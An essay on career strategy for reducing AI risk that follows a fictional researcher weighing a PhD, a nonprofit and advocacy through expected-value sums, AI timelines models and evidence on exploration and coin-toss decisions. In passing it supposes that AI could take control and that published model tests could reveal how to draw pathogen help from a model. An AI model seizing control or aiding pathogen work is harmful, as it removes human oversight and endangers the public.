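*How much does performance differ between people?*, a research review by Daniel and Todd, finds that performance differs far more in some fields than in others. The top 1% of start-ups funded by the investor Y Combinator account for more than four-fifths of the portfolio's total market value. Among scientists with long careers, the most cited 1% get around 7% of the citations. The most prolific 1% write 4.0% of the papers, which is only slightly more than the share of output from the top 1% in jobs such as cooking (about 3.7%).

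These are past results, and luck alone can concentrate results among a few people, as it does in a lottery. For career advice, it matters whether anyone can identify the top performers beforehand. In science this is partly possible, since past citations predict future ones and scores in the International Mathematical Olympiad predict later success in mathematics. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predictable heavy tails are common in complex work whose output has no practical ceiling. But they call this debatable, and their review left them slightly less confident of it than before.

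Such large differences plausibly arise because some projects require several steps and fail if any step fails, so a small difference in ability at each step becomes a large difference in the result. Suppose a founder must get ten things right, from the first grant to the first client. Someone with an 80% chance at each will succeed at all ten about 11% of the time, and someone with a 90% chance will do so about 35% of the time. Where abilities add instead of multiply, differences between people's results stay fairly small.

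Newer evidence is consistent with multiplication but doesn't prove it. *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors* (Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis, 2026) compared how well three statistical distributions fit the most successful members of five groups: German fighter aces of the Second World War, American grant winners in biology and in computer science, American Olympic swimmers and French Olympic fencers. In all five, the best fit was a lognormal distribution, the kind that results when many independent gains multiply. Its tail is heavy, but not so heavy that one or two people account for nearly all of the success. The most successful of the 524 biologists had a total about thirteen times the median.

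Nobody has a comparable distribution for how much people reduce the risk of catastrophe. Citations, grants and market value are stand-ins that can exaggerate differences in ability, for example when researchers cite a paper because others have cited it. If the pattern carries over to reducing risk, fit deserves a lot of weight. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that in a field with predictable heavy tails, someone could expect to produce several times as much by moving from a path where they would be at the 80th percentile to one where they would be at the 90th or 95th.

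### Ruth's three paths

Ruth can now try to put numbers on her offers. She thinks of the fellowship as a first step into advocacy, because after her year on the committee she would campaign for a law requiring AI companies to test whether their models help people make pathogens. For each path, she estimates the chance of success, the contribution if it succeeds and, to allow for replaceability, the share of that contribution that would not have happened without her. The units of contribution are arbitrary, so only the ratios between paths matter.

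| Path | Chance of success | Contribution if successful | Share that would not have happened anyway | Expected contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhD | 0.6 | 10 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Founding | 0.1 | 80 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| Advocacy | 0.3 | 25 | 0.7 | 5.25 |

The nonprofit ranks first even though it will probably fail. But if Ruth halves her estimate of its chance of success to 5%, its expected contribution falls to 3.2 and advocacy ranks first. The two paths have equal expected contributions when the nonprofit's chance is about 8%. Ruth can hardly know whether a new organisation has a 7% or a 10% chance, at least until she has looked at how similar ones fared.

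Another problem with picking the path with the highest estimate is that this estimate tends to be too high. Suppose all three paths were really worth 4, and Ruth's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 2. On average, the highest of her three estimates would be about 5.7. With ten paths, it would be about 7.1. Her estimate of each path would be unbiased, but she would tend to choose the path she had overestimated most. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse with more options and rougher estimates.

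The usual remedy is to move each estimate towards a prior mean, the value Ruth would have expected of a typical option before studying the details. She should move the least reliable estimates furthest. If true values and errors both follow a normal distribution, the proportion of the distance she keeps is

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of the error).

Say the prior mean is 4. Ruth knows a fair amount about doctorates, so she keeps 0.8 of that estimate's distance from 4. She keeps 0.6 for advocacy and only 0.2 for founding, which amounts to believing that the variance of her error about the nonprofit is four times the variance among the options themselves. The results are:

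- PhD: 4 + 0.8 × (3.0 − 4) = 3.2
- Founding: 4 + 0.2 × (6.4 − 4) = 4.48
- Advocacy: 4 + 0.6 × (5.25 − 4) = 4.75

Advocacy now leads, though Ruth's original estimates haven't changed. The lead is narrow and depends on more guesses, since founding would come first again if she kept more than about 0.31 of its distance. The normal distribution may also be wrong. If a few new organisations are worth vastly more than the rest, a very high estimate is more likely to be true, and she should perhaps shrink it less. I would treat all of these rankings as rough.

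### Harm

The estimates so far assume that each path either succeeds or has no effect, but Ruth's nonprofit could also do harm by publishing a test that shows someone how to get useful answers about pathogens out of a model. If she gives this a 5% chance, puts the damage at 40 and again attributes 0.8 of it to her decision, the expected loss is 1.6. The expected contribution of founding then falls from 6.4 to 4.8, which is below that of advocacy even before any shrinking.

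Advocates can also do damage, for instance by making AI safety look like one political party's project. A 10% chance of losing 10 units, with the same 0.7 share, would reduce advocacy's expected contribution from 5.25 to 4.55, and founding would rank highest again. Ruth therefore has to look for possible harm in every path, including those that seem respectable.

Mistakes do more harm when the person making them has more leverage. 80,000 Hours adds that powerful people are more tempted to bend the rules, and that others become afraid to disagree with them. It suggests that people who gain power keep a group of advisers who knew them beforehand and don't depend on their goodwill.

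80,000 Hours generally advises against jobs that do substantial harm, even when the benefits seem greater. Its early material sometimes defended such jobs on grounds of replaceability, meaning that somebody else would do the harm anyway. The 2015 post argues against this defence with the example that it would be wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman was about to shoot them. The advice is relevant to jobs at AI companies, though people disagree about whether that work is harmful. Karnofsky's *Jobs that can help with the most important century* tells readers to expect that somebody will consider their work on AI useless or harmful whatever they do, so they can't rule out every job that has critics.

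### Starting from aptitudes

Karnofsky's approach to careers starts with aptitudes, which are broad skills such as building organisations, research, communication or gaining political influence. A person asks which of these they could become unusually good at, tries it, and keeps developing it if it goes well. The best jobs fifteen years from now are hard to foresee, but someone excellent at running organisations will probably be useful in many of them.

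Karnofsky's list of AI jobs follows the same logic by setting out the skills each job requires. Research and engineering on AI safety need technical ability, though not necessarily a background in AI. Government work suits generalists but probably takes a long time to have an effect. He expects the list to change a lot from year to year, which is a good reason not to choose a five-year training programme to qualify for one job on it.

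Ruth would find these questions easier to answer. She can learn within months whether she is good at running experiments or persuading officials, but she may never learn whether a successful nonprofit is worth 80 units or 20. However, this approach relies mostly on fit, and a person can become excellent at something that no pressing problem requires. It also gives her little help if she is equally good at two things. In practice the two approaches have become more similar. 80,000 Hours now advises people early in their careers to build useful skills, and it uses leverage to decide which skills are useful.

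### Taking the best upside

Another way to avoid the full calculation is to focus on how paths turn out if things go well. 80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* recommends listing possible long-term paths and imagining the best 5% or 10% of outcomes for each. The person then changes or drops any path that could do serious damage to the world or to their own life, makes a backup plan, and seriously considers the remaining path with the best upside.

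The argument for comparing paths by expected contribution relies on a difference between helping others and helping oneself. A 10% chance of saving 200 lives saves 20 on average, which is better than a 90% chance of saving 10, which saves 9 on average. For themselves, most people would take $10 million for certain over a 20% chance of $100 million, because the first few million make most of the difference to their own lives. 80,000 Hours therefore recommends being ambitious about impact but cautious about rent, health and dependants. Its example of a good backup is Bill Gates's option to return to Harvard if Microsoft had failed. Even for an altruist, giving up a certain $2 billion in donations for a 20% chance of $10 billion is not obviously wise, since the last billions are harder to spend well.

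For Ruth, the rule favours the nonprofit even when she halves its chance of success. A 5% chance of 80 units still falls within the best 10% of outcomes, and averaged over that tenth it beats the 25 that advocacy offers. However, advocacy came out ahead in her sums for that case. The rule is a decent shortcut when extreme successes account for most of a path's value, but it can hide the difference between unlikely and very unlikely successes.

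Having a backup narrows the gap. The sums counted a failed nonprofit as worth nothing, but Ruth might well find out within two years that it had failed, and could then try something else. If that second attempt were worth 2.5 units, founding with a 5% chance would score 3.2 + 0.95 × 2.5, or about 5.6, slightly ahead of advocacy's 5.25. A backup would also add some value after a failed campaign, though she might take longer to recognise that the campaign had failed.

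Overconfident people should be wary of the rule. In a survey, more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball said they expected to play professionally, but only about 2% did. 80,000 Hours' impression is that people who want to do good are more often underconfident. That may be true of those who come for advice, but founders are a different group. The optimiser's curse is also strongest for the spectacular, poorly understood outcomes that people following the rule look for.

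### Are the numbers worth anything?

Ruth made up every number in her table. If the nonprofit's chance of success could be anywhere from 5% to 20%, its contribution if it succeeds from 40 to 160, and the share due to her from 0.6 to 1, its expected contribution could range from 1.2 to 32. A critic could fairly say that her figure of 6.4 just puts a number on a feeling.

The best reply is that Ruth would be guessing anyway. If she turns down the nonprofit because it "probably won't work", she has judged its chances and how much success would matter without writing either down. Writing them down shows her which guesses affect the decision. Even if she were certain to succeed in the PhD, it would score only 5.0, still behind advocacy, so she doesn't need a more precise estimate of completion rates. The PhD could compete only if she raised her estimate of what the research is worth or how much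 of it is due to her. The nonprofit's score depends mainly on whether anybody would use the tests.

Ruth can investigate that by asking a few AI companies and biosecurity officials. *Benjamin Todd on the key ideas of 80,000 Hours* (Wiblin, Harris and Todd, 2020) describes an academic who thought at length about spending a sabbatical year in another place but hadn't considered visiting for a week. Todd recommends starting with the tests that take the least effort, usually conversations, and moving on to more demanding ones only if necessary. He also warns readers not to rely too heavily on 80,000 Hours' career rankings, which are meant to help them think of options. This reply supports using the numbers to decide what Ruth should find out, but not treating 6.4 as a reason to quit her job.

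### Too little feedback

Another objection is that people improve by finding out quickly when they are wrong, which work on catastrophic risk rarely allows. Someone who writes papers about the danger of asteroids can't tell whether the papers make the Earth any safer, whereas someone who builds a satellite network to track asteroids can count the ones it finds, and someone who earns money to donate can count the money. On this view, most people should prefer work whose results they can check, even if other work is more valuable in theory, because without feedback they will work less hard and improve more slowly.

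Ruth can get some feedback without knowing her effect on the final risk. Other researchers can try to repeat her experiments, and officials can tell her whether they used her memo. Melchin discovered her strengths by seeing how other analysts did the same tasks, without having to estimate how much good the civil service was doing. But people can start working for the feedback itself, as when a doctoral student collects citations for years on papers that make no AI system safer.

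I think a weaker form of the objection still holds, as a reason to rate a path lower when both the quality of the work and whether anyone uses it stay unclear for years. The nonprofit does rather well by this measure, because Ruth would soon notice if nobody wanted its tests. Advocacy does worse, since a bill can fail because of an election or pass because of a scandal, and either way the campaigners may learn very little about how good their work was.

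### The demands of maximising

*This is your most important decision* argues that anyone who would spend six minutes discussing where to go for a two-hour dinner should be willing to spend up to 4,000 hours researching a career, since each is 5% of the time the choice affects. But 4,000 hours is about two years of full-time work, and few people would still be thinking clearly by the end. A theory that predicts 100-fold differences between paths also gives the people in Cai and Mo's survey who always wanted the best possible option a strong reason never to stop looking.

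80,000 Hours advises people to settle for "good enough" in their personal lives and be ambitious only about impact. Its *Summary* adds that a path that feels like a constant struggle is probably not sustainable, and so probably not the best one even for impact. That is often true, but on this argument Ruth's happiness matters only because it keeps her productive. If she could do slightly more good by being miserable for forty years, the argument would give her no reason to refuse.

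Ruth needs a separate moral view for that, one that lets people keep part of their lives for themselves. 80,000 Hours accepts that everyone has priorities besides moral ones, but its formula leaves them out. She could first decide what she requires, such as a salary that covers the rent or a job in the same city as her partner, and compare only the paths that meet those conditions. If only the PhD does, she can take it even with a score of 3.

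## When to stop studying or exploring and act

Ruth's scores give a unit of good the same weight whether it comes next year or in 2040. But if she starts the PhD in autumn 2027, most of her useful work won't come until about 2032. By then, companies and governments may have made the decisions about AI that matter most. Whether she should do the PhD first depends on how long people can still influence events and how much more useful five years of study would make her.

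### A model of waiting

The window is the period in which people can still influence events. It might close because AI takes control, because a small group uses AI to seize power, or because someone solves the problem permanently. If the hazard h, the yearly rate at which the window closes, is constant, the probability that the window is still open after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. The window then lasts 1/h years on average.

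If Ruth goes straight to work, she contributes 1 unit a year until the window closes, so her expected total is 1/h. If she studies for five years, she contributes 0.3 a year as a student, since doctoral students do produce some research, and m a year afterwards. Her expected total is then

0.3 × (1 − e^(−5h)) ÷ h + m × e^(−5h) ÷ h.

The part before the plus sign covers the five years of study and the rest covers everything after them. Studying wins if this total is greater than 1/h. Multiplying both sides by h and then dividing by e^(−5h) turns the condition into

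m > 0.7e^(5h) + 0.3.

| Hazard h | Average time left | Chance the window lasts five years | Productivity m needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 78% | 1.20 |
| 0.2 | 5 years | 37% | 2.20 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 years | 14% | 5.47 |

To be worthwhile, the PhD has to make Ruth only 20% more productive if the window lasts 20 years on average, but more than five times as productive if it lasts two and a half. A gain that large seems unlikely from any course of study.

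If Ruth's thesis work were worth 0.6 a year instead of 0.3, the threshold at a hazard of 0.2 would fall from 2.20 to 1.69. But she would also learn by working. If five years in a job would raise her output to 1.5, the threshold would rise by 0.5 at every hazard, because her output after the PhD would have to exceed what she could have reached without it. Retirement makes little difference. With a 40-year career, the threshold at the lowest hazard is 1.24 instead of 1.20.

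Ruth doesn't know the hazard, and averaging the three values would give her the wrong threshold. If she thinks each is equally likely, the threshold is only about 1.4, much closer to the figure for the slowest scenario than to the middle one. Most of the years in which she could contribute belong to the slow scenario, so it has the most influence on the result. The calculation assumes that a year of work is equally valuable in all three scenarios, and much of the argument about timelines is over that assumption.

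### The dispute about PhDs

In early 2023 an adviser at 80,000 Hours, writing in a personal capacity, argued that the decision to do a PhD should depend much more on personal fit than on timelines. People were treating the median forecast as a date. A public forecast at the time had a median of July 2027 for AGI, but it also gave a 41% chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that the forecast's conditions had already been met. Even if all work after AGI were worthless, someone who delayed their career by six years would keep about 45% (41/91) of its value, so the delay would be worth it if it slightly more than doubled what they could do. The adviser added that a PhD is more like a junior research job than more years of school.

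Those forecasts imply a hazard of about 0.13. At that rate, Ruth's five-year PhD would have to make her about 1.7 times as productive to be worth doing, which is demanding but not absurd.

One critic agreed about personal fit but thought the calculation badly understated the urgency, because it valued a year of work the same whenever it happened. The critic estimated that the AI safety community was growing by at least 40% a year and would probably still be growing by 10% to 20% a year when the danger arrived. Someone who helps such a community grow does more good by starting earlier, since the people they bring in will bring in others. Research also has steps that must be done in order, so ten people working for ten years can achieve far more than a hundred people working for one.

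If the value of a year's work falls at a rate g as more people arrive, the model can include this by adding g to the hazard. With g at 0.1, the threshold for Ruth's PhD rises from about 1.7 to 2.5.

The adviser replied that some work becomes more valuable later. People who work shortly before AGI will know much better what it looks like, and a field full of newcomers needs experienced researchers to direct them. If these effects made work 10% more valuable each year, that rate would be subtracted from the hazard instead, and the threshold would fall to about 1.1. The adviser also pointed out that someone who takes a PhD gives up their most junior years of work, which are probably their least valuable, and that leaving a PhD is easier than getting into one.

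Perhaps most of the value lies in the last few weeks before the window closes, when a company or government has to decide what to do. In the model, this does not change the threshold for choosing training. With a constant hazard, the chance that the crisis comes while Ruth is still training equals the share of the expected time before the window closes that she spends training. Concentrating the value in the crisis favours training only if the hazard is higher after she graduates than before.

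Todd's career is a small piece of evidence for starting early. In a transcript published by 80,000 Hours, Todd recalls that the organisation put out a small call for people to work on AI in 2015 or 2016. Todd kept building effective altruism instead, partly because its members could switch to another problem if AI turned out not to be the most pressing one. Many of those who answered the call now hold senior positions in nonprofits, safety teams and governments, and Todd almost regrets not joining them. However, people who joined in 2016 had about a decade to rise, and someone who joins in 2027 would not have that long if the shortest timelines are right.

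Another commenter argued that if timelines have shortened, fewer people in the community should do PhDs. Each person's decision would still depend mainly on fit, but the fit would need to be better than before. That seems right, and an excellent candidate with an excellent supervisor could still choose a PhD.

### Which future to plan for

In the same interview, which Qureshi recorded in May 2026, Todd described three scenarios. In the fastest, companies automate AI research within a couple of years and AGI follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop producing gains or become too expensive to scale up, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades. These scenarios correspond roughly to the three hazards in the table.

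Some people argue for acting as if the fastest scenario were true, because if AGI comes soon, the world will be least prepared and the fewest people will be working on the problem, so each of them will matter more. The critic of the 2023 post suggested that, if the three scenarios were equally likely, the community might put 70% of its effort into the shortest and 15% into each of the others. In Ruth's model, her threshold would rise from about 1.4 to 2.0 if a year of work were worth ten times as much in the fastest scenario as in the others.

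Todd counters that a new graduate can do very little in the fastest scenario, while someone who has worked their way up in government for ten years might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much. Todd therefore suggests looking for the year in which a person's growing ability crosses the falling leverage of work on AI. Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever* presents the same idea as a question about when a person's own impact will peak, instead of when AGI will arrive.

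The table below uses invented numbers for Ruth and for a senior official, and assumes that the three scenarios are equally likely.

| Scenario | Leverage of skilled work | Ruth's ability by then | Ruth's impact | Official's ability by then | Official's impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 5 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Middle | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 22 |
| Slow | 1 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Ruth should plan for the middle scenario and the official for the fast one, though they agree about everything except their own abilities. For Ruth, the middle scenario is only slightly better to plan for, and if she came to think the fast one was twice as likely, she should plan for that instead. One commenter thought that following such a narrow result could backfire, because someone who spends years preparing for a future they consider unlikely may find it hard to stay motivated.

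With ten years of preparation, the threshold is 0.7e^(10h) + 0.3, which is 5.5 at a hazard of 0.2 and 38.5 at a hazard of 0.4. A tenfold gain in influence would therefore justify the wait in the middle scenario but not in the fast one. But Todd's official gained that influence by working in government rather than studying it, so the example supports taking the fellowship at least as much as doing the PhD.

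In an August 2026 post on the EA Forum, one writer rejects the smooth curve. The writer argues that in normal times a person might earn about two "impact points" a year for more than thirty years, so it makes sense to collect credentials first. As AI approaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all thinking, a few short windows could account for most of a person's impact, and nobody can reliably predict when they will open. The writer put the chance that AI could fully automate its own research within a year at about 10%, and thought that on such assumptions a six-year PhD before doing anything useful "seems insane". The writer recommends preparing broadly, staying close to where decisions happen and re-examining plans every few months.

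The post mainly compares the situation to March 2020, when governments suddenly had to respond to Covid. Some of the most important people then had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly. Others had spent years writing pandemic plans that nobody had wanted until then, so the comparison supports both preparation and agility. The writer has also seen people who knew very little about a policy topic become leading experts on it within twelve months, which is encouraging, but doesn't report how many others tried.

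Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, made a similar case to young researchers at a Stanford conference in June 2026. According to the abridged transcript in Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：如果AGI三年内到来，读博士还有意义吗？* (2026), the talk grew out of a conversation with a strong graduate student. The student said that AGI might arrive within three years, then a few minutes later described a plan to finish the PhD in a few years, do a postdoc and apply for university posts. Sohl-Dickstein thought the plan contradicted the student's beliefs. He argued that if AI is about to transform society, the traditional safe career is also very risky, so people may as well do something interesting that they would be proud of.

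The student may have been more consistent than this suggests. Someone who gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving within three years can sensibly plan for the other 70%, particularly if they could do little in the first case. Sohl-Dickstein's advice about choosing a project is harder to dismiss. A researcher might spend two years on a result, only for someone to get a better one with a single prompt to the newest model. Sohl-Dickstein recommends projects that improve as computing power grows, and neglected ones such as AI safety. Ruth's m therefore depends on her thesis topic, and she should ask her supervisor what would be left of the project if models became ten times better at coding.

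*Letter to a PhD student*, by Bessis, gives nearly opposite advice. Bessis argues that most doctoral students feel like impostors and tend to underestimate themselves, so a PhD is a bad time to be distracted by talk of AGI. A student may be better placed to benefit from AI than the professors they admire. This is good advice for someone afraid of becoming useless. It doesn't answer Ruth's question about when her work would reduce the risk, because a successful academic career could still come too late.

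### How fast AI is moving

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling every four months. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

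Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares eighteen months of predictions with what happened. In 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon, at an 80% success rate, to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expect within six months takes six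 to eighteen months.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a study that METR carried out inside Anthropic in October 2026. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

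The finding had a large effect on some forecasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Even in his version of their model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4%.

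By contrast, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google DeepMind's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Yet *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), published in The News International a month later, reports that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, calls AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. Both statements could be true if AI has made several steps much faster while the slowest step still depends on people. A company may also want to sound careful in a safety report but emphasise its speed in an interview.

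Time horizons have their own weaknesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared the trend with the work that AI does inside companies. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

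Much of this disagreement comes from differences between tasks. Developers can train a model intensively on problems with answers that a computer can check, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the speed-up it found since 2024 may not extend to other work. Newsroom America describes two of METR's tests of judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A field that depends on such judgement could take longer to automate than the software results suggest.

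Toby Ord is among those who expect a longer wait. In an interview with Wiblin, he gave 2038 as his median estimate for the arrival of AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science, but he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

The choice between these forecasts makes a large difference for Ruth. Suppose she expects people to keep some influence for a while after AI research is automated, and puts the median date for the window closing at late 2029, two years after she would start. The hazard is then about 0.35, and the PhD would have to make her 4.3 times as productive. If she uses Ord's 2038 instead, the hazard is about 0.06, and the PhD would have to make her about 1.3 times as productive.

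Most forecasts made since 2024 have been too slow, which is a good reason to put more weight on the early dates than a careful person would have done then. But the forecasts change quickly. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in a single quarter. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at only about 65% of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, and by summer they had revised this to 75%. Ruth could see perhaps twenty such updates during a five-year commitment, so she should give a lot of weight to how easily she could leave each option.

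### How long to explore

Ruth might put off choosing by trying several kinds of work. The secretary problem, a well-known problem in mathematics, appears to show how long she should do this. In it, an employer interviews a known number of candidates in random order, can rank them only against those seen so far, and must accept or reject each on the spot. The employer counts anyone but the very best candidate as a failure.

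The best strategy is to reject an initial fraction x of the candidates and then take the first who beats everyone before them. Suppose the best candidate appears a fraction t of the way through the list, where t is greater than x. The employer reaches them only if the best of the earlier candidates was in the rejected fraction, which has a probability of x/t. Adding this up over all values of t from x to 1 gives a success probability of x × ln(1/x). This is highest when x is 1/e, or about 37%, and the success probability is then also about 37%.

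If Ruth applied the rule to a 40-year career, she would explore for nearly 15 years and settle down at about 38, but almost none of the rule's assumptions hold for careers. She has three offers at once, so she can compare them directly. She can often return to a path she left, although a particular job may have gone. She can learn roughly how good a job is, not only how it ranks, and the second-best career would hardly be a failure. That last difference alone greatly shortens the exploring phase. With 100 candidates whose quality is spread evenly between bad and excellent, an employer who wants the best hire on average should pass over only about the first nine, instead of 37.

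The rule also leaves out the work Ruth could have done in her best available job during each year she spends looking. Bandit problems include this loss. They are named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull gives both a payout and information about that machine. A gambler who always plays the machine that has paid best so far may never discover a better one, while one who keeps trying them all wastes pulls on bad machines.

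In the 1970s the mathematician John Gittins found an exact solution for when the gambler discounts future payouts at a constant rate and a machine changes only when somebody plays it. The gambler gives each machine a separate score and plays the one with the highest score. A machine the gambler knows little about scores above its expected payout, because they can keep playing it if it turns out to be good and stop if it doesn't. This gap shrinks as the discount rate rises. A constant chance that the game ends has the same effect as a discount rate, so shorter timelines should make Ruth explore less, but not stop exploring altogether.

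Careers aren't quite bandit problems either, since skills improve with practice and jobs change even when you aren't in them. The general advice to try uncertain options with a high upside early, while there is time to use what you learn, still fits. Jess Whittlestone, whom Todd describes in the interview, was a philosophy student at Oxford who couldn't see how to have much impact as a philosopher. She explored policy and nonprofits, joined the Behavioural Insights Team, which brings evidence about behaviour into policy, and moved from there into AI ethics. She later led AI policy at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Todd tells the story partly because she came to find the subject fascinating only after working on it. Hers is one success picked from many careers, but it shows that interests at 21 can be a poor guide.

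### What a test is worth

Ruth doesn't always have to take a job to learn about it. The value of information is how much she can expect her decision to improve if she learns something before making it. Suppose a safe path is worth 5, and an untried one is worth 12 with probability 0.25 and 1 otherwise. The untried path's expected value is 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.75, so without more information, Ruth should take the safe path.

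Suppose a test would tell her for certain which kind of path the untried one is. A quarter of the time she would learn that it is worth 12 and take it. The rest of the time she would take the safe path. Her expected value would be 0.25 × 12 + 0.75 × 5, or 6.75. The test is worth 1.75, so she should take it if the time, money and opportunities she gives up for it are worth less than that.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If this one were right 80% of the time, whether or not the path was worth 12, a good result would raise the probability that it is worth 12 from 25% to 57%. Ruth would then take the path. Her expected value before the test would be 5.8, so the test would be worth only 0.8. At 60% accuracy, the test would be worth nothing, because the untried path would have an expected value of about 4.7 even after a good result, and she would choose the safe path whatever the result. Before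 she spends a month on a test, she should therefore ask which result would change her mind.

The same numbers can be used to judge when a job is worth trying for a year. If they are yearly amounts, and Ruth can learn the value of the untried path in a year and then return to the safe one, she gives up an average of 1.25 units in the trial year (5 minus 3.75) and gains an average of 1.75 in each later year. Even at a hazard of 0.4, she can expect about two more years after the trial, with a total gain of about 3.6 units, so the trial is well worth it. A person with very short timelines may therefore have good reason to refuse a five-year PhD and still spend a year finding out what they are good at.

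If the university would let Ruth defer her place, that would favour the fellowship, because she could spend a year on the committee and start the PhD in 2028 if she disliked the work or AI progress slowed. If she started with the PhD, she could leave after a year, but the committee would presumably have given the fellowship to someone else, and she would have learned about research rather than policy.

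### Cheap tests for each path

Ruth can learn most of what she wants to know in much less than a year. She can start small, as Todd advises, and go further only while the results are good and could still change her decision. The steps below suit her offers, but someone without offers could use most of them.

| Path | An afternoon | A week or two | One to three months | A reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
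| PhD or research job | Talk to two of the supervisor's students and one who left | Reproduce one result from the group's latest paper | Finish a small project with a mentor and write it up | She likes reading about experiments but avoids running them |
| Founding | Ask five possible users how they test models now | Offer two of them a rough version for free | Run one pilot with the co-founder on a fixed budget | Users praise the idea but never arrange a second call |
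| Policy work | Ask a committee aide to go through last week's diary | Write a two-page memo on an unfamiliar bill in three hours and ask the aide to criticise it | Take a short placement, or draft a reply to a government consultation | She can't bear to hand in work that is only good enough |
| Advocacy | Sit in on a campaign's planning call | Phone ten legislators' offices about one bill | Get several organisations to sign a joint letter | After a few refusals, she finds reasons not to phone |

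Ruth should write down beforehand what would make her stop, because after three months working on a pilot with a friend she will be tempted to count polite interest as demand. She should also allow for being a beginner. A clumsy first memo is weak evidence about her ability, and she will have stronger evidence if her third is no better. The afternoon tests are best for learning facts about the job, such as how often a supervisor meets students, while the longer ones also teach her something about herself. None of them can show her what the fourth year of a doctorate feels like, so it is worth finding the student who left.

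With three offers open, the order of the inquiries also matters. An email to each about deferral should come first, since it takes ten minutes and could make it possible to do both the PhD and the fellowship, one after the other. The calls to possible users should come next, since five conversations may be enough to find out that nobody would use the nonprofit's tests.

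## Experiments on career decisions and on predicting performance

If Ruth makes all these calls and still can't decide, she could toss a coin. The economist Steven Levitt persuaded thousands of undecided people to do that, then asked them how they were getting on.

### Letting a coin decide

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) describes a website that collected virtual coin tosses for about a year from January 2013. Visitors picked a decision they were struggling with, rated their happiness and tossed the coin. Heads usually meant making the change, and tails meant leaving things as they were for at least two months. Levitt surveyed them two and six months later. Of the 22,511 usable tosses, 2,186 were about quitting a job, 1,203 about going back to school and 893 about starting a business.

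People who made a change were happier afterwards than people who didn't, but they were also younger and less likely to be married, so something other than the change could explain the difference. Most evidence about careers has this problem. A coin toss avoids it by splitting people into two groups that are alike on average.

After two months, 63% of people had followed the coin toss, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On important questions, such as jobs and relationships, the figure was 56%, and heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to change. People also overestimated how soon they would act. Among those who had been certain they would make the change, only about 80% of those who got heads and fewer than half of those who got tails had done so within two months.

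Levitt estimated how much making a change affected happiness by dividing the difference in happiness between the heads and tails groups by the difference in the share of people who changed. For important questions, the heads group was about 0.24 points happier on a ten-point scale after six months. If the coin affected happiness only through the 11 in 100 people who changed because of it, those people gained an average of about 0.24 ÷ 0.11, or 2.2 points, a very large gain of roughly one standard deviation. After two months, the estimated gain was much smaller and could easily have been due to chance.

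The results for individual questions are less reliable. The table gives the six-month estimates for the questions closest to Ruth's situation, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Levitt's standard errors.

| Question | Extra changes per 100 people who got heads | Effect of changing on happiness | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 11 | +2.2 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
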